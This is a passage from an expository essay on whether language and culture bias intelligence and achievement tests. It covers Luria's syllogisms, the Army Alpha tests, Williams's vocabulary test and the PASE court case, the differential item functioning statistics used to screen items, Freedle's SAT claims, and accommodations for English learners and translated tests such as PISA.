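| Mixed | 5.7 | 1.3 | 7.5 |

The table shows the average number of correct answers out of eight, where guessing would give about four. The scores in the last column are weak evidence of reasoning, because a child could get those problems right without using the premises. Luria's problem about whether cotton grows in cold, damp England had the same weakness, since the villagers he tested already knew what cotton needs.

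Children who started with made-up creatures, such as bangas, got 94% of those problems right. They had no experience of bangas to consult, so the question could only be about what the experimenter had just said. With birds, children could also take the question to be whether birds really have wheels, and they usually answered no. Their explanations fit this account. They were right 112 times out of 115 when they justified an answer from the premises alone, but only a little over half the time when they justified it from what they knew about the world.

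Children did well on the problems about made-up creatures only when those problems came first. After the contradictory problems, they often said no to questions about bangas when the answer was yes, perhaps because they had decided that the experimenter was playing tricks. Those who had done well with bangas got an average of only 1.6 of the eight contradictory problems right a few minutes later, under the same instruction to pretend. Only one child reasoned from the premises fairly consistently throughout. Four-year-olds can evidently make the inference, but they have little control over when they use it.

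### Is recognizing the question a skill?

Defenders of Luria's conclusion argue that Cole and Scribner had no good reason to reinterpret it. Cole and Scribner's research reproduced his results in other regions, and they first accepted much the same explanation as he and Piaget, in which purely logical deduction comes after reasoning from experience. They later suggested that the test-takers had cared more about other things than about the tester's problem, and that even answers that looked illogical might reflect the same abstract ability as correct ones.

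The last suggestion goes too far, since it leaves no answer that could count against a person's logic. But the replications don't settle the matter in Luria's favor, because the two sides disagree about why people gave their answers, not about what the answers were.

Better evidence comes from changing the order of the tasks. Hawkins and colleagues describe a study of the Vai, another Liberian people, published by Scribner and Cole in 1981. Adults who did the syllogisms at the end of a session, after tasks such as defining words and judging grammar, justified their answers from the premises more often than those who did them early. The earlier tasks could have shown the first group that the syllogisms were also about words, but could hardly have taught them logic.

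Schools give people much more practice at this. Cole and colleagues note that Kpelle pupils learned to solve hypothetical problems and to learn things detached from any immediate situation. Cole and Scribner think that schooling encourages people to look for a rule behind a task and to realize that other rules are possible. Scribner described the syllogism as part of a genre of talk that people learn to recognize, along with the settings where it is used.

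On this view, Luria was right that schooling changes how people answer, but he probably overestimated how much it changes. The children in Manhattan could make simple deductions years before most formal teaching, so this ability does not require a long education. But they did attend school, and adults may already have been asking them pretend questions at home, so the study can't show how people learn to recognize such questions without either experience.

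Whether a test should count this skill depends on what the test is meant to measure. A teacher choosing pupils for secondary school may reasonably want to count it, because lessons depend on it, but a psychologist who wants to know whether farmers can reason does not. In one Kpelle riddle, the rule was that a rice farmer got anything he saw in the bush. A farmer spotted a leopard, a trapper caught it and a hunter shot it. The eighth graders applied the rule and gave the leopard to the farmer. Unschooled adults tended to give it to the hunter, which is defensible as a judgment about who deserved the leopard but wrong under the rule.

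## Intelligence test items and differences between groups

Luria and Cole travelled to remote villages to test people whose background differed greatly from their own. During the First World War, the United States Army had many such people in its training camps. Robert Yerkes, then president of the American Psychological Association, persuaded the army to let psychologists test recruits' intelligence, in the hope of matching men to jobs. According to Slate (2013), they tested 1,726,000 soldiers.

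The psychologist Carl Brigham, who had worked on the tests, explains in *A Study of American Intelligence* (1923) that men who could read and speak English took a written test called Alpha. All others took Beta, which used pictures and designs, with instructions in pantomime. Men with low Alpha scores had to take Beta as well, but in the rush testers graded some men on the wrong test.

The last of Alpha's eight parts covered general information. Recruits completed each sentence by underlining one of four choices, according to the copy in San José State University's *US Army Group Examination IQ Test 2014* (2014). One item required them to know that Crisco, a cooking fat, was a food product rather than a patent medicine, a disinfectant or a toothpaste. Another required them to know that Velvet Joe advertised tobacco, as Mental Floss explains.

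Asking about advertised products makes some sense, because among people who have seen the same advertisements, those who notice and remember more will probably know more of the answers. But a man who had arrived from Naples three years earlier had seen far fewer advertisements, so his ignorance of Crisco was little evidence of a poor memory. The historian Daniel Kevles, cited in Slate, makes the same complaint about many of the army's questions. The psychologists claimed that the questions measured "native" ability, yet recruits needed considerable cultural background to answer them.

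Brigham used the results to compare immigrants, native-born Americans and Black Americans. Immigrants who had lived longer in the United States scored higher, as expected if the scores depended partly on English and on familiarity with American life. But Brigham argued that the rise in intelligence was only apparent, and concluded that each wave of immigrants had been less intelligent than the one before. Yerkes wrote a foreword warning citizens not to ignore "the menace of race deterioration". In 1930 Brigham withdrew the conclusions and described his study as without foundation.

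The brand names can't have caused most of the distortion in scores, because they took up only a small share of one part of Alpha. But most of the other parts also required recruits to read English, which could lower an immigrant's score throughout the test.

### Williams's vocabulary test

The psychologist Robert Williams thought that American intelligence tests treated Black test-takers in much the same way. *Nondiscriminatory Testing Of Minority and Exceptional Children* (Alley and Foster, 1978) repeats one of his examples, a question about the date of Washington's birthday. It comes from a Wechsler test, part of the most widely used family of intelligence tests. The scoring rules give credit for February 22, George Washington's birthday, but not to a person who thinks of the Black educator Booker T. Washington and answers April 5.

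In 1972 Williams reversed the situation with the Black Intelligence Test of Cultural Homogeneity, a multiple-choice test of 100 words and phrases as Black Americans then used them. An "alley apple", for example, is a brick. He gave it to 100 Black and 100 white high-school students in St. Louis, aged 16 to 18. The Black students averaged about 87 right answers and the white students 51.

The white students' lower scores do not show that they were less intelligent, since they had grown up hearing different words. Williams showed that a tester can produce a very large gap between two groups just by choosing the vocabulary. A vocabulary score therefore measures ability only to the extent that the people being compared have had similar chances to learn the words.

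Williams chose his words because white people would not know them, whereas the people who wrote ordinary intelligence tests did not choose theirs to exclude Black children. His result proves that a test can be biased, but finding out whether a particular ordinary test is biased, and by how much, requires examining that test. Judge Grady, of the federal district court in Chicago, made this point in *Parents in Action on Special Ed. (PASE) v. Hannon* (1980), a case in which Williams testified. The judge wrote that every trade and ethnic group has words that outsiders don't know, so anyone could devise countless tests that outsiders would fail.

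Williams also gave the court examples in which he had changed only the wording. Black children had trouble when asked to point to the toy "behind the sofa", but all of them understood "in back of the couch". They also did better when a squirrel was described as "fixing to climb" a tree than when it was described as "beginning to climb" it. This is better evidence than the vocabulary test because the task stayed the same. However, the judge pointed out that neither sentence came from the tests at issue in the case.

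### Comparing people with the same total score

To look for unfair items, testers compare people from two groups who have the same total score. If these people have different chances of getting an item right, the item shows differential item functioning (DIF). Comparing how many people in each group get the item right isn't enough, because one group may be better at whatever the test measures and would then do better even on fair items.

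The usual way to measure it is the Mantel-Haenszel method, which two medical statisticians devised in the 1950s. Testers sort everyone by total score and count right and wrong answers at each level. They call the group that they expect to have an advantage the reference group, and the other the focal group. Here is an invented item with only two score levels and 100 people from each group at each level:

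| Total score | Reference group: right | Reference group: wrong | Focal group: right | Focal group: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower | 60 | 40 | 45 | 55 |
| Higher | 80 | 20 | 68 | 32 |

The odds of a right answer are the number right divided by the number wrong. At the lower level, the odds are 60/40 = 1.5 for the reference group and 45/55 = 0.82 for the focal group, so the reference group's odds are 1.83 times as high. At the higher level, the odds are 4 and 2.125, a ratio of 1.88.

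The method combines the levels into a single common odds ratio. For each level, the tester multiplies the reference group's right answers by the focal group's wrong answers and divides by the number of people at that level. The sum of these values goes on top. The sum on the bottom uses the reference group's wrong answers and the focal group's right answers:

common odds ratio = (60 × 55/200 + 80 × 32/200) / (40 × 45/200 + 20 × 68/200) = 29.3 / 15.8 ≈ 1.85

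A ratio of 1 would mean no DIF. Testers often convert the ratio to another scale:

−2.35 × ln(1.85) ≈ −1.45

The logarithm turns a ratio of 1 into 0 and treats an advantage for either group alike. The minus sign makes the value negative when the item is harder for the focal group, and the 2.35 converts the result to the item difficulty units used by the Educational Testing Service (ETS), which develops the SAT college admissions test. ETS sorts items into categories A, B and C. Roughly, values between −1 and 1 go into A, and values of at least 1.5 in either direction go into C if there are enough test-takers to rule out chance. The invented item falls near the top of B.

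Another measure expresses DIF in percentage points. Neil Dorans, a researcher at ETS, describes it in *Unfair Treatment vs. Confirmation Bias?* (2010) as the focal group's actual success rate minus the rate it would have if its members did as well as reference test-takers with the same total scores. In the example, the focal group's success rate is 56.5% rather than 70%, a loss of 13.5 points, so its members lose an average of about an eighth of a mark on the item.

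A DIF analysis doesn't show why an item is harder for one group. The group's members may misread a word, or they may know less about a topic that belongs on the test, as with the city children and the frogs. The common odds ratio can also miss DIF when an item favours one group among low scorers and the other among high scorers, because the two effects may cancel out.

### The child who starts a fight

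The PASE case concerned Black children whom Chicago schools had placed in classes for the "educable mentally handicapped". Black children made up 62% of the city's pupils but 82% of the pupils in these classes. Two of the children in the case had spent years in the classes after scoring low on intelligence tests, until psychologists found that they had normal intelligence and learning disabilities. The children's lawyers blamed racial bias in the tests, which were the Stanford-Binet and two editions of the Wechsler scale for children.

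Williams was the only expert for the children who tried to show bias in particular items, and some of his examples were simply misunderstandings of a word. When he asked one boy the colour of rubies, the boy thought of a woman called Ruby and said, "Well, she's black." Another boy, asked where Chile was, said it was at home on the shelf. A third, asked about losing a friend's ball, took "ball" to mean a part of the body and said he would take the friend to the hospital.

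The judge thought a competent examiner would notice such answers to the rubies and Chile questions and ask again, although the manual also warned examiners to stick closely to its procedures. He called the worry about the ball farfetched. The publisher had already dropped the rubies question from the revised edition and reworded the Chile question as "In what continent is Chile?" No one knows how often children made these mistakes. Williams gave no figures, and the lawyers never produced the scoring sheets, where examiners had to write down each child's words.

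The most famous item was about what to do if a much smaller child starts a fight with you. Children got full marks for saying they would walk away or not hit back. Williams and other critics objected that Black communities taught children to hit back. A child brought up this way might think the question was about family rules, when the tester wanted to know whether the child understood that the opponent's smaller size mattered. Terrence Hines, a school psychologist who testified for the school board, said children understood the question better when the examiner stressed that the other child was *much smaller*.

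The court heard evidence from two studies of this item. In one, the item was about as hard for Black children as for white children, relative to the other items on the test. In the other, Black children failed it about twice as often as white children. The judge relied on the second study and found strong reason to believe that the item was racially biased.

Both studies can be right, and the second is not evidence of bias in this item. Suppose that 40% of low scorers and 10% of high scorers fail an item, whichever group they belong to, so that there is no DIF. If 80% of one group and 20% of the other are low scorers, 34% of the first group and 16% of the second will fail the item. The judge seems to have recognized this problem elsewhere in the opinion, where he accepted that Black children averaged lower on every item but refused to treat that as proof that every item was biased.

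Item statistics published around the time of the trial also did not support the critics. In 1979 Frank Miele reported that the fight item was the 42nd easiest for Black children and the 47th easiest for white children. Relative to the other items, it was therefore slightly easier for Black children. Some of them may still have failed it because they had learned to hit back, but this can't have happened often enough to make the item unusually hard for them as a group.

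### Can people recognize an unfair item?

Judge Grady reviewed the tests question by question and found eight Wechsler items and one Stanford-Binet item biased or suspect. These included the question about rubies, the fight item, and one about what the stomach does, which Williams said many Black children answered with "It growls." Grady thought so few items were very unlikely to cause a child to be placed in the wrong class, and the school board won.

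He had judged most of the items by reading them. In a study published the same year, Jonathan Sandoval and Mary Miille tested how well people can judge items this way. They gave 45 items from the revised Wechsler test to 100 Black, Mexican American and white university students. Earlier results had shown that a third of the items were especially hard for Black children, a third were especially hard for Mexican American children, and a third were about equally hard for everyone. The students had to say which of these three categories each item belonged to.

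The students could not tell the items apart, and the Black and Mexican American students were no more accurate than the white ones. This casts equal doubt on the judge's list of unfair items and his confidence that the others were fair. It also casts doubt on critics' claims that a particular item is obviously biased.

University students may have been poor judges because they no longer thought like children. An adult who reads the question about rubies is unlikely to think of the name Ruby. Counting children's own answers gives better evidence.

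### Jensen's defence of the tests

In 1980 the psychologist Arthur Jensen published *Bias in Mental Testing*, which argued that intelligence tests were not biased against Black Americans. One of his main arguments was that items kept almost the same order of difficulty for Black and white test-takers. If Black test-takers had misunderstood certain words, the items containing those words should have ranked as more difficult for them than for white test-takers.

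Jensen also found that Black Americans averaged slightly better on verbal tests than on nonverbal ones, and better on tests full of cultural references than on tests designed to avoid them. If unfamiliar words explained the gap, one would expect the opposite, so this is strong evidence against unfamiliar vocabulary as the main cause. However, a nonverbal test still has instructions, and its format can be unfamiliar, as the metal box was to the Kpelle adults.

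The main reply to Jensen is that comparisons between items cannot detect a disadvantage that affects all of them equally. On a 40-item test, for example, something unrelated to ability might lower every score in one group by four marks, spread evenly over the items. A person from this group who scores 24 would have scored 28 without the disadvantage. A tester looking for DIF will match this person with someone from the other group who scored 24, and the two will do equally well on each item. The items will also have the same order of difficulty in both groups. The tester will therefore find no DIF, even though the test understates one group's ability by four marks.

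Matching test-takers on total score inherently has this limit, because the total contains the same disadvantage as the items. Dorans notes that the average DIF across a test is typically close to zero, so if some items are harder for a group than its total score predicts, others must be easier.

Judge Grady found it hard to believe that every item was biased. He counted 328 items on the revised Wechsler test and thought a few fair ones would have got in by chance. This is a good argument against hundreds of separate wording mistakes, but a weaker one against a single cause that affects the whole session. One of the children's own witnesses found such a cause. The two children named in the case had trouble telling sounds apart, so they may have misheard some of what the examiner said.

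To explain a whole group's lower scores, though, misunderstood words would have to lower scores on mazes and on repeating lists of numbers about as much as on vocabulary. They probably wouldn't do that alone.

Researchers can look for an even disadvantage by comparing scores with something outside the test. Dorans cites research showing that Black students earn somewhat lower college grades than their SAT scores predict. If the test hid much of their ability, one might expect their grades to be higher than predicted. But college work also depends on language, and a misunderstanding that lowers test scores could lower grades too.

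Part of the quarrel over Jensen's book came from the word "bias". A critical reviewer in The New York Review of Books accused him of using it in a technical sense that did not answer ordinary readers' questions. A statistician may call a test unbiased if its scores predict the same things equally well for both groups, while most people take "biased" to mean unfair. Lorrie Shepard, a specialist in educational testing, later argued that bias in the tests could not explain away the difference between the groups, but that Jensen's evidence did not show that the tests were free of bias.

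### Easy and hard words on the SAT

The SAT grew out of the army tests, since Brigham led the work on its first version in the 1920s. In 2003 Roy Freedle, who had worked at ETS, claimed that its verbal section was biased. Compared with white students who had the same total score, Black students did slightly worse on easy items and slightly better on hard ones. Freedle thought this was because easy items use common words, which can have different meanings and associations in different communities, while hard items use rare words, which students mostly learn at school or from books, with one fairly precise meaning.

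The model from the first section produces this pattern. Members of its two groups take the intended reading 95% and 70% of the time, and *g* is still 0.1. A student from the first group with an ability of 0.8 on an easy item and 0.3 on a hard one will get them right 76.5% and 29% of the time. To reach almost the same total, a student from the second group needs more ability, for example 0.9 and 0.52. This student will get the easy item right 66% of the time and the hard one 39%. Misreading can therefore affect DIF statistics even when it is equally common on all items.

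Freedle proposed giving Black students a second score based only on the harder half of the verbal test. Researchers at ETS objected to how he calculated its benefit. Dorans explains that Freedle left out students who skipped a question when he calculated the percentage who got it right. If 100 students take a test, 50 skip a late question and 40 answer it correctly, the success rate is 40%, but it rises to 80% if the students who skipped are left out. With those students included, the benefit of the second score was much smaller. The harder half was also a less reliable measure for Black students than the easier half, because most of them found many of its questions too hard. *Examining Freedle's Claims About Bias and His Proposed Solution* (Dorans and Zeller, 2004) adds that the authors' own DIF analyses of the old tests did not agree with Freedle's.

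Santelices and Wilson (2010), in *Unfair Treatment?*, repeated Freedle's analysis on newer tests and tried to answer the technical criticisms of it. They concluded that verbal items did work differently for Black and white students, and that the testing industry had an obligation to investigate.

Researchers then disagreed about how strong the pattern was. Freedle claimed a negative correlation between an item's DIF and the share of students who get it right; a correlation of 0 would mean no pattern. For one 1999 test, Santelices and Wilson found −0.41 in one sample of Californian students and −0.14 in another, though both had answered the same questions. Dorans repeated the calculation with all 28,753 Black and 227,931 white students who had taken that test nationwide, and emphasized a correlation of −0.18. But that correlation is based on the success rate of Black students alone. Santelices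 and Wilson had used the success rate of all students, and the corresponding correlation in Dorans's table is −0.29. On a 1994 test, using only Black students' success rates, he found almost no correlation (−0.02).

The pattern therefore seems real on some tests. Dorans says he never disputed that it exists, but he doubts that it shows unfairness. Hard items measure lower-scoring students less reliably, and he argues that this alone could produce a weak negative correlation. Freedle's explanation remains possible, but the correlation isn't enough to confirm it. That would require evidence that Black and white students understand the common words differently.

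The effects of individual items were also small. On the 1999 test, Black students' success rate on the item least favourable to them was 9 percentage points lower than that of white students with the same total score. Of the 468 verbal items in that year's tests, 452 (96.6%) fell into category A, 15 into B and one into C, and Black students did better than expected on the category C item. ETS had been trying out new items and screening them for DIF since the late 1980s, so these figures measure what remained after screening, not how often item writers produce unfair questions.

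### More groups, and smaller ones

Screening for differential item functioning (DIF) has since become routine in school testing. In *Chapter 3 Test Fairness* of its 2020–21 technical report, Smarter Balanced, which provides tests to several American states, treats DIF as a form of measurement bias to be minimized. Such checks also cover pupils still learning English, for whom unfamiliar wording is a more obvious problem.

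Recent research suggests that the number of items with DIF depends partly on how testers group the test-takers. Testers usually compare groups by one characteristic at a time, such as girls with boys or Black pupils with white pupils. In 2021 Michael Russell and Larry Kaplan compared groups defined by several characteristics at once, such as sex, race and family income, and found more items with DIF. Broad categories can hide a difference that affects only some of their members. However, smaller groups make estimates less certain, and making more comparisons increases the likelihood of finding a difference by chance.

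Membership of even a narrow group only roughly predicts whether someone knows a word. Suppose 10% of a group misread an item that everyone else understands, and that misreading it lowers a pupil's chance of a right answer from 80% (*a* = 0.8) to 10% (*g* = 0.1). The group's success rate falls by only 7 percentage points, less than the 10 points at which Dorans and a colleague begin to call an item's DIF "more unusual".

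## Mathematics and science tests taken by English learners

American schools classify pupils as English learners if they need language support to follow ordinary lessons. Some are recent immigrants, and others grew up in the United States in families that speak another language. Testers know that many of these pupils will have trouble with the words of a test, but they don't know how much of the group's low scores this explains.

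English learners score a good deal lower than other pupils on mathematics and science tests. *Linguistic Complexity, Schematic Representations, and Differential Item Functioning for English Language Learners* (Martiniello, 2009) reports that 43% of fourth-grade English learners were below the basic level in mathematics on the 2009 National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a test of American pupils, compared with 16% of other pupils. In science, Michael Kieffer and colleagues (2009) found an average gap of about 0.75 standard deviations (a measure of how widely scores spread around their average) across 11 studies. If the scores follow a bell curve, about 77% of other pupils score higher than the average English learner.

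The education researcher Jamal Abedi argued that irrelevant language may cause most of these gaps. According to Avenia-Tapper and Llosa, he saw no evidence that English learners were less able to learn school subjects, and inferred that linguistic and cultural biases in the tests might be mainly responsible. In the model from the first section, his explanation is a low *u* rather than a low *a*.

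One weakness in the inference is that pupils who are just as able to learn may still have learned less, because their teachers taught them in a language they only partly understood. Even a test they understood perfectly would then show a gap. Kieffer and colleagues similarly proposed that the gap comes less from irrelevant language in the tests than from pupils lacking language skills they need for the subject itself.

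### Rewriting a word problem

If irrelevant wording lowers scores, simpler wording should raise them. Here is an invented item of the kind researchers simplify:

*If 600 grams of flour are apportioned equally among the four containers that a baker has purchased, what is the weight of the flour in each container?*

A simplified version might read:

*A baker has 600 grams of flour. She puts the same amount into each of 4 bowls. How many grams of flour go into each bowl?*

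The arithmetic and the answer, 150 grams, stay the same. The number of words hardly changes, but one sentence of 27 words becomes three sentences of at most ten. Common words replace "apportioned", "containers" and "purchased". The "if" clause becomes a plain statement, the passive verb becomes active, and the clause about what the baker has purchased disappears.

A careless rewrite can change the mathematics. If the new version said that the baker *divides* the flour by putting it into 4 bowls, pupils would know which operation to use. Abedi warned in Education Week (2013) that an ordinary dictionary can also give away the content of a question, for example by defining a scientific term that the pupil is supposed to explain. To avoid this, two groups of states developing shared tests designed pop-up glossaries that defined only words unrelated to the subject.

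To check whether simpler wording helps English learners in particular, researchers also give the original and simplified tests to native speakers. Suppose the simpler wording raises English learners' scores from 45% to 50% and native speakers' scores from 65% to 66%. The gap narrows by four points, which suggests the original wording was an obstacle mainly for English learners. If both groups gain five points, the new items may simply be easier for everyone.

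Abedi and Carol Lord tried this approach in *The Language Factor in Mathematics Tests* (2001). They gave 1,174 eighth graders a test that mixed original NAEP items with simplified ones. Scores on the simplified items were only slightly higher. English learners gained more than proficient speakers, but so did pupils from poorer families and pupils in average and low-level mathematics classes. The original wording was therefore probably a problem for some proficient speakers too.

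A later trial with middle-school pupils by Sato and colleagues (2010), summarized in REL Appalachia's *Ask A REL Response* (2019), also found that rewording mathematics questions helped English learners most. Native or fluent speakers who were weak in English as a school subject gained less, and those who were strong in it gained least. One would expect this order if the rewording removed a reading problem. The researchers concluded that the rewording left the mathematics unchanged. The size of the effect depended on how they calculated the scores.

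### Wording and item difficulty

Researchers can also look for effects of wording in existing test results. *Final Report of Language Background as a Variable in NAEP Mathematics Performance* (Abedi, Lord and Plummer, 1997) compared eighth graders by the language they spoke at home. In one test booklet, pupils who spoke only English at home scored 43% on the long items, and pupils who always spoke another language scored 32%. On items whose question and answer choices each fitted on one line, the two groups scored 53% and 46%.

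The gap was therefore 11 points on long items and 7 on short ones. If length alone caused this difference, it accounts for 4 of the 11 points. A large part of the gap did not depend on length, but the total effect of language could still be more than 4 points because short items can also contain difficult words.

Martiniello made a more careful comparison, using the results of 68,839 fourth graders, including 3,179 English learners, who took a state mathematics test in 2003. Martiniello matched pupils on their mathematics results and checked each item for differential item functioning (DIF). Ten specialists in language and education rated the vocabulary and grammar of each item, leaving out mathematical terms because pupils were supposed to know them.

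Among the 34 items scored as right or wrong, the more complex the wording, the harder the item tended to be for English learners compared with other pupils of similar measured ability. The correlation between complexity and this gap in difficulty was 0.58, which is strong for this kind of research. Diagrams, tables and equations that showed how the quantities were related reduced the effect, but pictures of the objects in the problem did not. A drawing of a baker beside the flour problem would probably not help, but a diagram of 600 grams split into four equal parts might. Together, wording and diagrams accounted for about two-thirds of the variation in the gap from item to item.

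Martiniello also had 24 Spanish-speaking fourth graders read items aloud, explain them in Spanish or English, and say what they did not understand. When they used a visual aid to work out text they couldn't fully follow, it was usually a diagram or an equation.

These results do not prove that wording caused the difficulty. Questions about data and probability had more complex wording than the rest of the test, and English learners did unexpectedly badly on them, perhaps because they had been taught less about these topics. But once Martiniello took wording and diagrams into account, the topic no longer made a significant difference. She recommended simplifying the questions to test whether wording was the cause.

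Research on individual words and grammatical forms has been less consistent. In the earlier studies that Martiniello reviews, rare words did not significantly widen the gap between English learners and other pupils on a mathematics test taken by third and eighth graders in Delaware. *Examining the Effects of Linguistic Complexity on Emergent Bilinguals' Academic Content Performance* (Rowe, 2023) analysed mathematics and biology tests from Massachusetts high schools. In biology, difficult vocabulary made items harder for everyone and generally put English learners at a further disadvantage. Complex noun phrases had this effect in mathematics, where adding vocabulary to the analysis did not help explain the gap. Biology items with more relative clauses, such as "that a baker has purchased", were easier.

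A word's frequency in English is also a poor guide to whether an English learner knows it. Martiniello found that some of the words causing trouble were common ones that children usually learn at home. A child who speaks Spanish at home and English at school may know "triangle" but not "refrigerator". Freedle similarly argued that common words can be a greater problem than rare ones, but these children often don't know the word at all, rather than giving it another meaning.

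### Trials of simpler wording, glossaries and extra time

Schools can help English learners by changing how a test is given without changing what it is meant to measure. These changes, called accommodations, include simpler wording, dictionaries, glossaries, translations and extra time. Researchers have published several meta-analyses, which average the effects found in many trials. The largest of those compared here is *Are Accommodations for English Learners on State Accountability Assessments Evidence-Based?* (Rios, Ihlenfeldt and Chavez, 2020). An earlier one is *The Effects of Test Accommodations for English Language Learners* (Li and Suen).

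| Meta-analysis | Trials | Average gain, in standard deviations | Other results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kieffer and colleagues (2009) | 11 | 0.04 | 0.18 for English dictionaries and glossaries |
| Li and Suen (2012) | 19 | 0.16 | 0.57 for pupils with little English |
| Rios and colleagues (2020) | 26 | 0.16 | No single type reliably above zero |

A gain of 0.16 is about a fifth of the science gap. It would move the average English learner from scoring below 77% of other pupils to scoring below about 72%. The glossary gain in the first row is slightly larger, at about a quarter of the science gap. But the newer and larger analysis by Rios and colleagues was less favourable to glossaries. Its averages work out at about 0.15 for dictionaries and glossaries, 0.09 for translated tests and 0.05 for simplified English, and none of these was clearly different from zero.

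That does not mean the true effects are zero. Just over half of the results in their comparison came from samples of fewer than 100 pupils, so a modest benefit would be easy to miss. Results also varied between trials much more than chance would explain.

Whether a dictionary helps may depend on how much time pupils have. In a 2011 meta-analysis, Pennock-Roman and Rivera found a gain of 0.23 from dictionaries and glossaries when time was generous. When time was tight, only pop-up glossaries helped, with a gain of 0.29. This makes sense because looking up a word on paper takes longer. However, the first figure rests on only three results and the second on only two. In *On the Effectiveness of Pop-Up English Language Glossary Accommodations for EL Students*, Cohen, Tracy and Cohen (2017) later tried pop-up glossaries with third and seventh graders on real state tests and found inconsistent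 benefits.

There is even less evidence on extra time alone. Rios and colleagues had only three results on it, too few to compare it with other accommodations, although 85% of the testing programmes they surveyed allowed flexible timing in mathematics. Researchers had studied simplified English often, but in 2017–18 only Kentucky offered it as an accommodation in mathematics, and no programme offered it in reading. Some of the other programmes may have written their tests in plain English for everyone, which would not count as an accommodation.

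Reviewers still disagree about what to recommend. In a 2012 update covering 20 studies, Kieffer and two colleagues made simplified English for all pupils their first recommendation. The National Center on Educational Outcomes also considers the evidence for simplified English some of the strongest, along with that for Spanish translations for pupils who can read them. Li and Suen found no sign that simplification worked better than other methods. Plain wording still seems worth using because it needs no special arrangements on test day, but these results give little reason to expect large gains.

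### Why most of the gap remains

One possible reason is that schools give pupils the wrong help. For example, a Spanish speaker who has only attended school in English may not know the mathematical terms in a Spanish glossary. Kopriva and colleagues (2007) randomly assigned accommodations to 272 English learners in South Carolina. Pupils whose accommodations matched their needs scored significantly higher than pupils who had none, while pupils with unsuitable or incomplete accommodations did no better than those without any.

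Teachers find it difficult to match accommodations to pupils. When Koran and Kopriva (2017) had experts judge recommendations for 114 pupils, the teachers' choices were not significantly better than a random set. Rios and colleagues found that only five testing programmes advised schools on which accommodations suited pupils at different levels of English. Average effects may therefore understate what well-chosen help can do, especially for beginners. Li and Suen's figure of 0.57 for pupils with little English is consistent with this, though Rios and colleagues found no significant difference by level of English.

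Pupils may also not know the mathematics or science. Understanding the flour problem does not help a child who has never learned to divide. The model in the first section implies that clearer wording raises scores less when ability is low. For this reason, Rios and colleagues expected smaller gains in mathematics and science than in reading and history. They found smaller gains, but their estimate of the difference was very uncertain.

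The way schools define English learners also keeps the group's scores low. Schools stop counting pupils as English learners once they become fluent, and new pupils with little English join the group. A school could therefore teach every child well and still report a large gap between English learners and other pupils each year.

Ferlazzo (2012), a blog for teachers of English learners, highlights a warning in the 2012 update that accommodations alone cannot be expected to eliminate the gap. The evidence therefore only partly supports Abedi's hypothesis. Irrelevant wording seems to make some items harder for English learners, but the trials do not show that it causes most of the gap. They can't rule this out either, because a pupil may have trouble with English that neither a glossary nor a simpler sentence can fix.

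### Is scientific language part of science?

Anyone who simplifies a test must decide which wording is irrelevant to the subject being tested. Avenia-Tapper and Llosa argue that researchers have often made this decision too quickly. In earlier studies, researchers usually accepted technical words such as "photosynthesis" as part of science, but treated passive verbs, long noun phrases and subordinate clauses as obstacles simply because they were complex.

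Scientists use nouns such as "evaporation" to treat a process as a thing that can be measured and compared, as in "evaporation increases with temperature". Avenia-Tapper and Llosa think that understanding such nouns may be part of knowing science at some ages. If so, a test that avoids them leaves out something it should measure. They raise the same concern about multiple-choice tests that never require pupils to follow or make a scientific argument.

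In their example, an item about the frog life cycle is harder for city children. Removing it might narrow the gap between city and country children, but the test would no longer cover a topic the tester wanted to measure. Teachers might then spend less time on the topic, which would leave the city children even further behind.

Avenia-Tapper and Llosa propose comparing the language of a test with the language of lessons and textbooks at the same grade. Features common in those lessons and textbooks count as relevant, however complex they are. They reviewed descriptions of science classes and texts and found comparisons, passives, relative clauses, long noun phrases and many general academic words. They found no descriptions of slang such as "awesome", references to American holidays, perfect tenses, compound sentences, or questions that begin without a question word, so these would count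 as irrelevant.

On a science test, this rule would allow the passive verb and the relative clause in the original flour problem, but not the perfect tense in "has purchased". It would probably also exclude "apportioned", unless the pupils' textbooks used that word.

The list of irrelevant features is less convincing than the rule. Avenia-Tapper and Llosa illustrate the relevant features with sentences from a science book for pupils. One sentence uses the perfect tense to describe a broken rock that is still solid "although the shape has changed". Another is a compound sentence that joins two statements with "but". Both forms are on the irrelevant list, apparently because earlier researchers had not recorded them in science lessons. However, Avenia-Tapper and Llosa caution that test writers should not use the lists directly, since nobody has yet fully described the language of each grade.

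People may also disagree when they apply the rule. Rowe asked four raters to count grammatical features in test items and decide whether each item contained vocabulary that belonged to the subject. The raters had trouble counting the irrelevant features consistently.

Wording can be common in textbooks without being necessary. A rule that allows test questions to use any wording common in textbooks would therefore excuse bad writing in a test if textbooks had the same faults. The rule also treats knowing science and knowing it in English as one skill. A girl who has studied science in Mexico for six years may be able to explain evaporation well in Spanish. Her low score on an English test may correctly predict that she will struggle with next year's textbook, but it doesn't show that she needs to learn about evaporation again.

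### The same test in different languages

Testing a Spanish-speaking student in Spanish would avoid some of the problems with English vocabulary, but her score would have to mean the same as a score on the English version. International tests depend on scores being equivalent across languages. The Programme for International Student Assessment (PISA), for example, compares the reading, mathematics and science results of 15-year-olds in many countries.

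El Masri, Baird and Graesser argue in *Language effects in international testing* that different language versions of a science test can never be strictly equivalent. Translators cannot keep everything about a question the same, because a word in one language may be rarer, longer or easier to guess than its counterpart in another. One PISA text they discuss contains the word "puerperal". An English-speaking pupil is unlikely to guess that puerperal fever affects women who have just given birth. The ordinary German name, *Kindbettfieber*, makes this much clearer because it literally means "childbed fever".

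El Masri and colleagues also see a conflict between comparing countries and treating language as part of science. If the construct includes the ability to read and argue in a scientific style, pupils who take the test in French show partly different skills from those who take it in Arabic. PISA can rank them on one scale only by treating the effects of language as irrelevant, but it also expects pupils to explain and evaluate scientific claims, which they can hardly do without language.

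Statistical studies have found differential item functioning (DIF) between language versions of tests. It is larger between distant languages, such as French and Arabic, than between related ones, such as French and Spanish. It is also larger between countries with different levels of wealth. One study of PISA science in the United States, Canada, Hong Kong and mainland China found that differences in what schools had taught were the main cause. DIF between two countries is therefore not a direct measure of bad translation.

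DIF analysis misses any disadvantage that affects all items equally, so it would also miss an Arabic version that was slightly harder to read throughout. El Masri and colleagues conclude that available methods cannot separate the effect of language from the rest of the score, and they acknowledge that they cannot say how large the effect is. Their conclusion is a good reason to distrust small differences between countries, but it does not show that large differences come from translation.

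Shorter and simpler texts would at least give translators less language to match. El Masri and colleagues compared a PISA science item with an item on the same general topic from TIMSS, another international test. The introductory text was 259 words long in the PISA item and 17 in the TIMSS item. A readability program rated the PISA text as suitable for ages 15 to 16, about the age of the pupils who take the test. El Masri and colleagues recommend writing for 12- or 13-year-olds instead, so that weaker readers have a better chance to show what they know about science.

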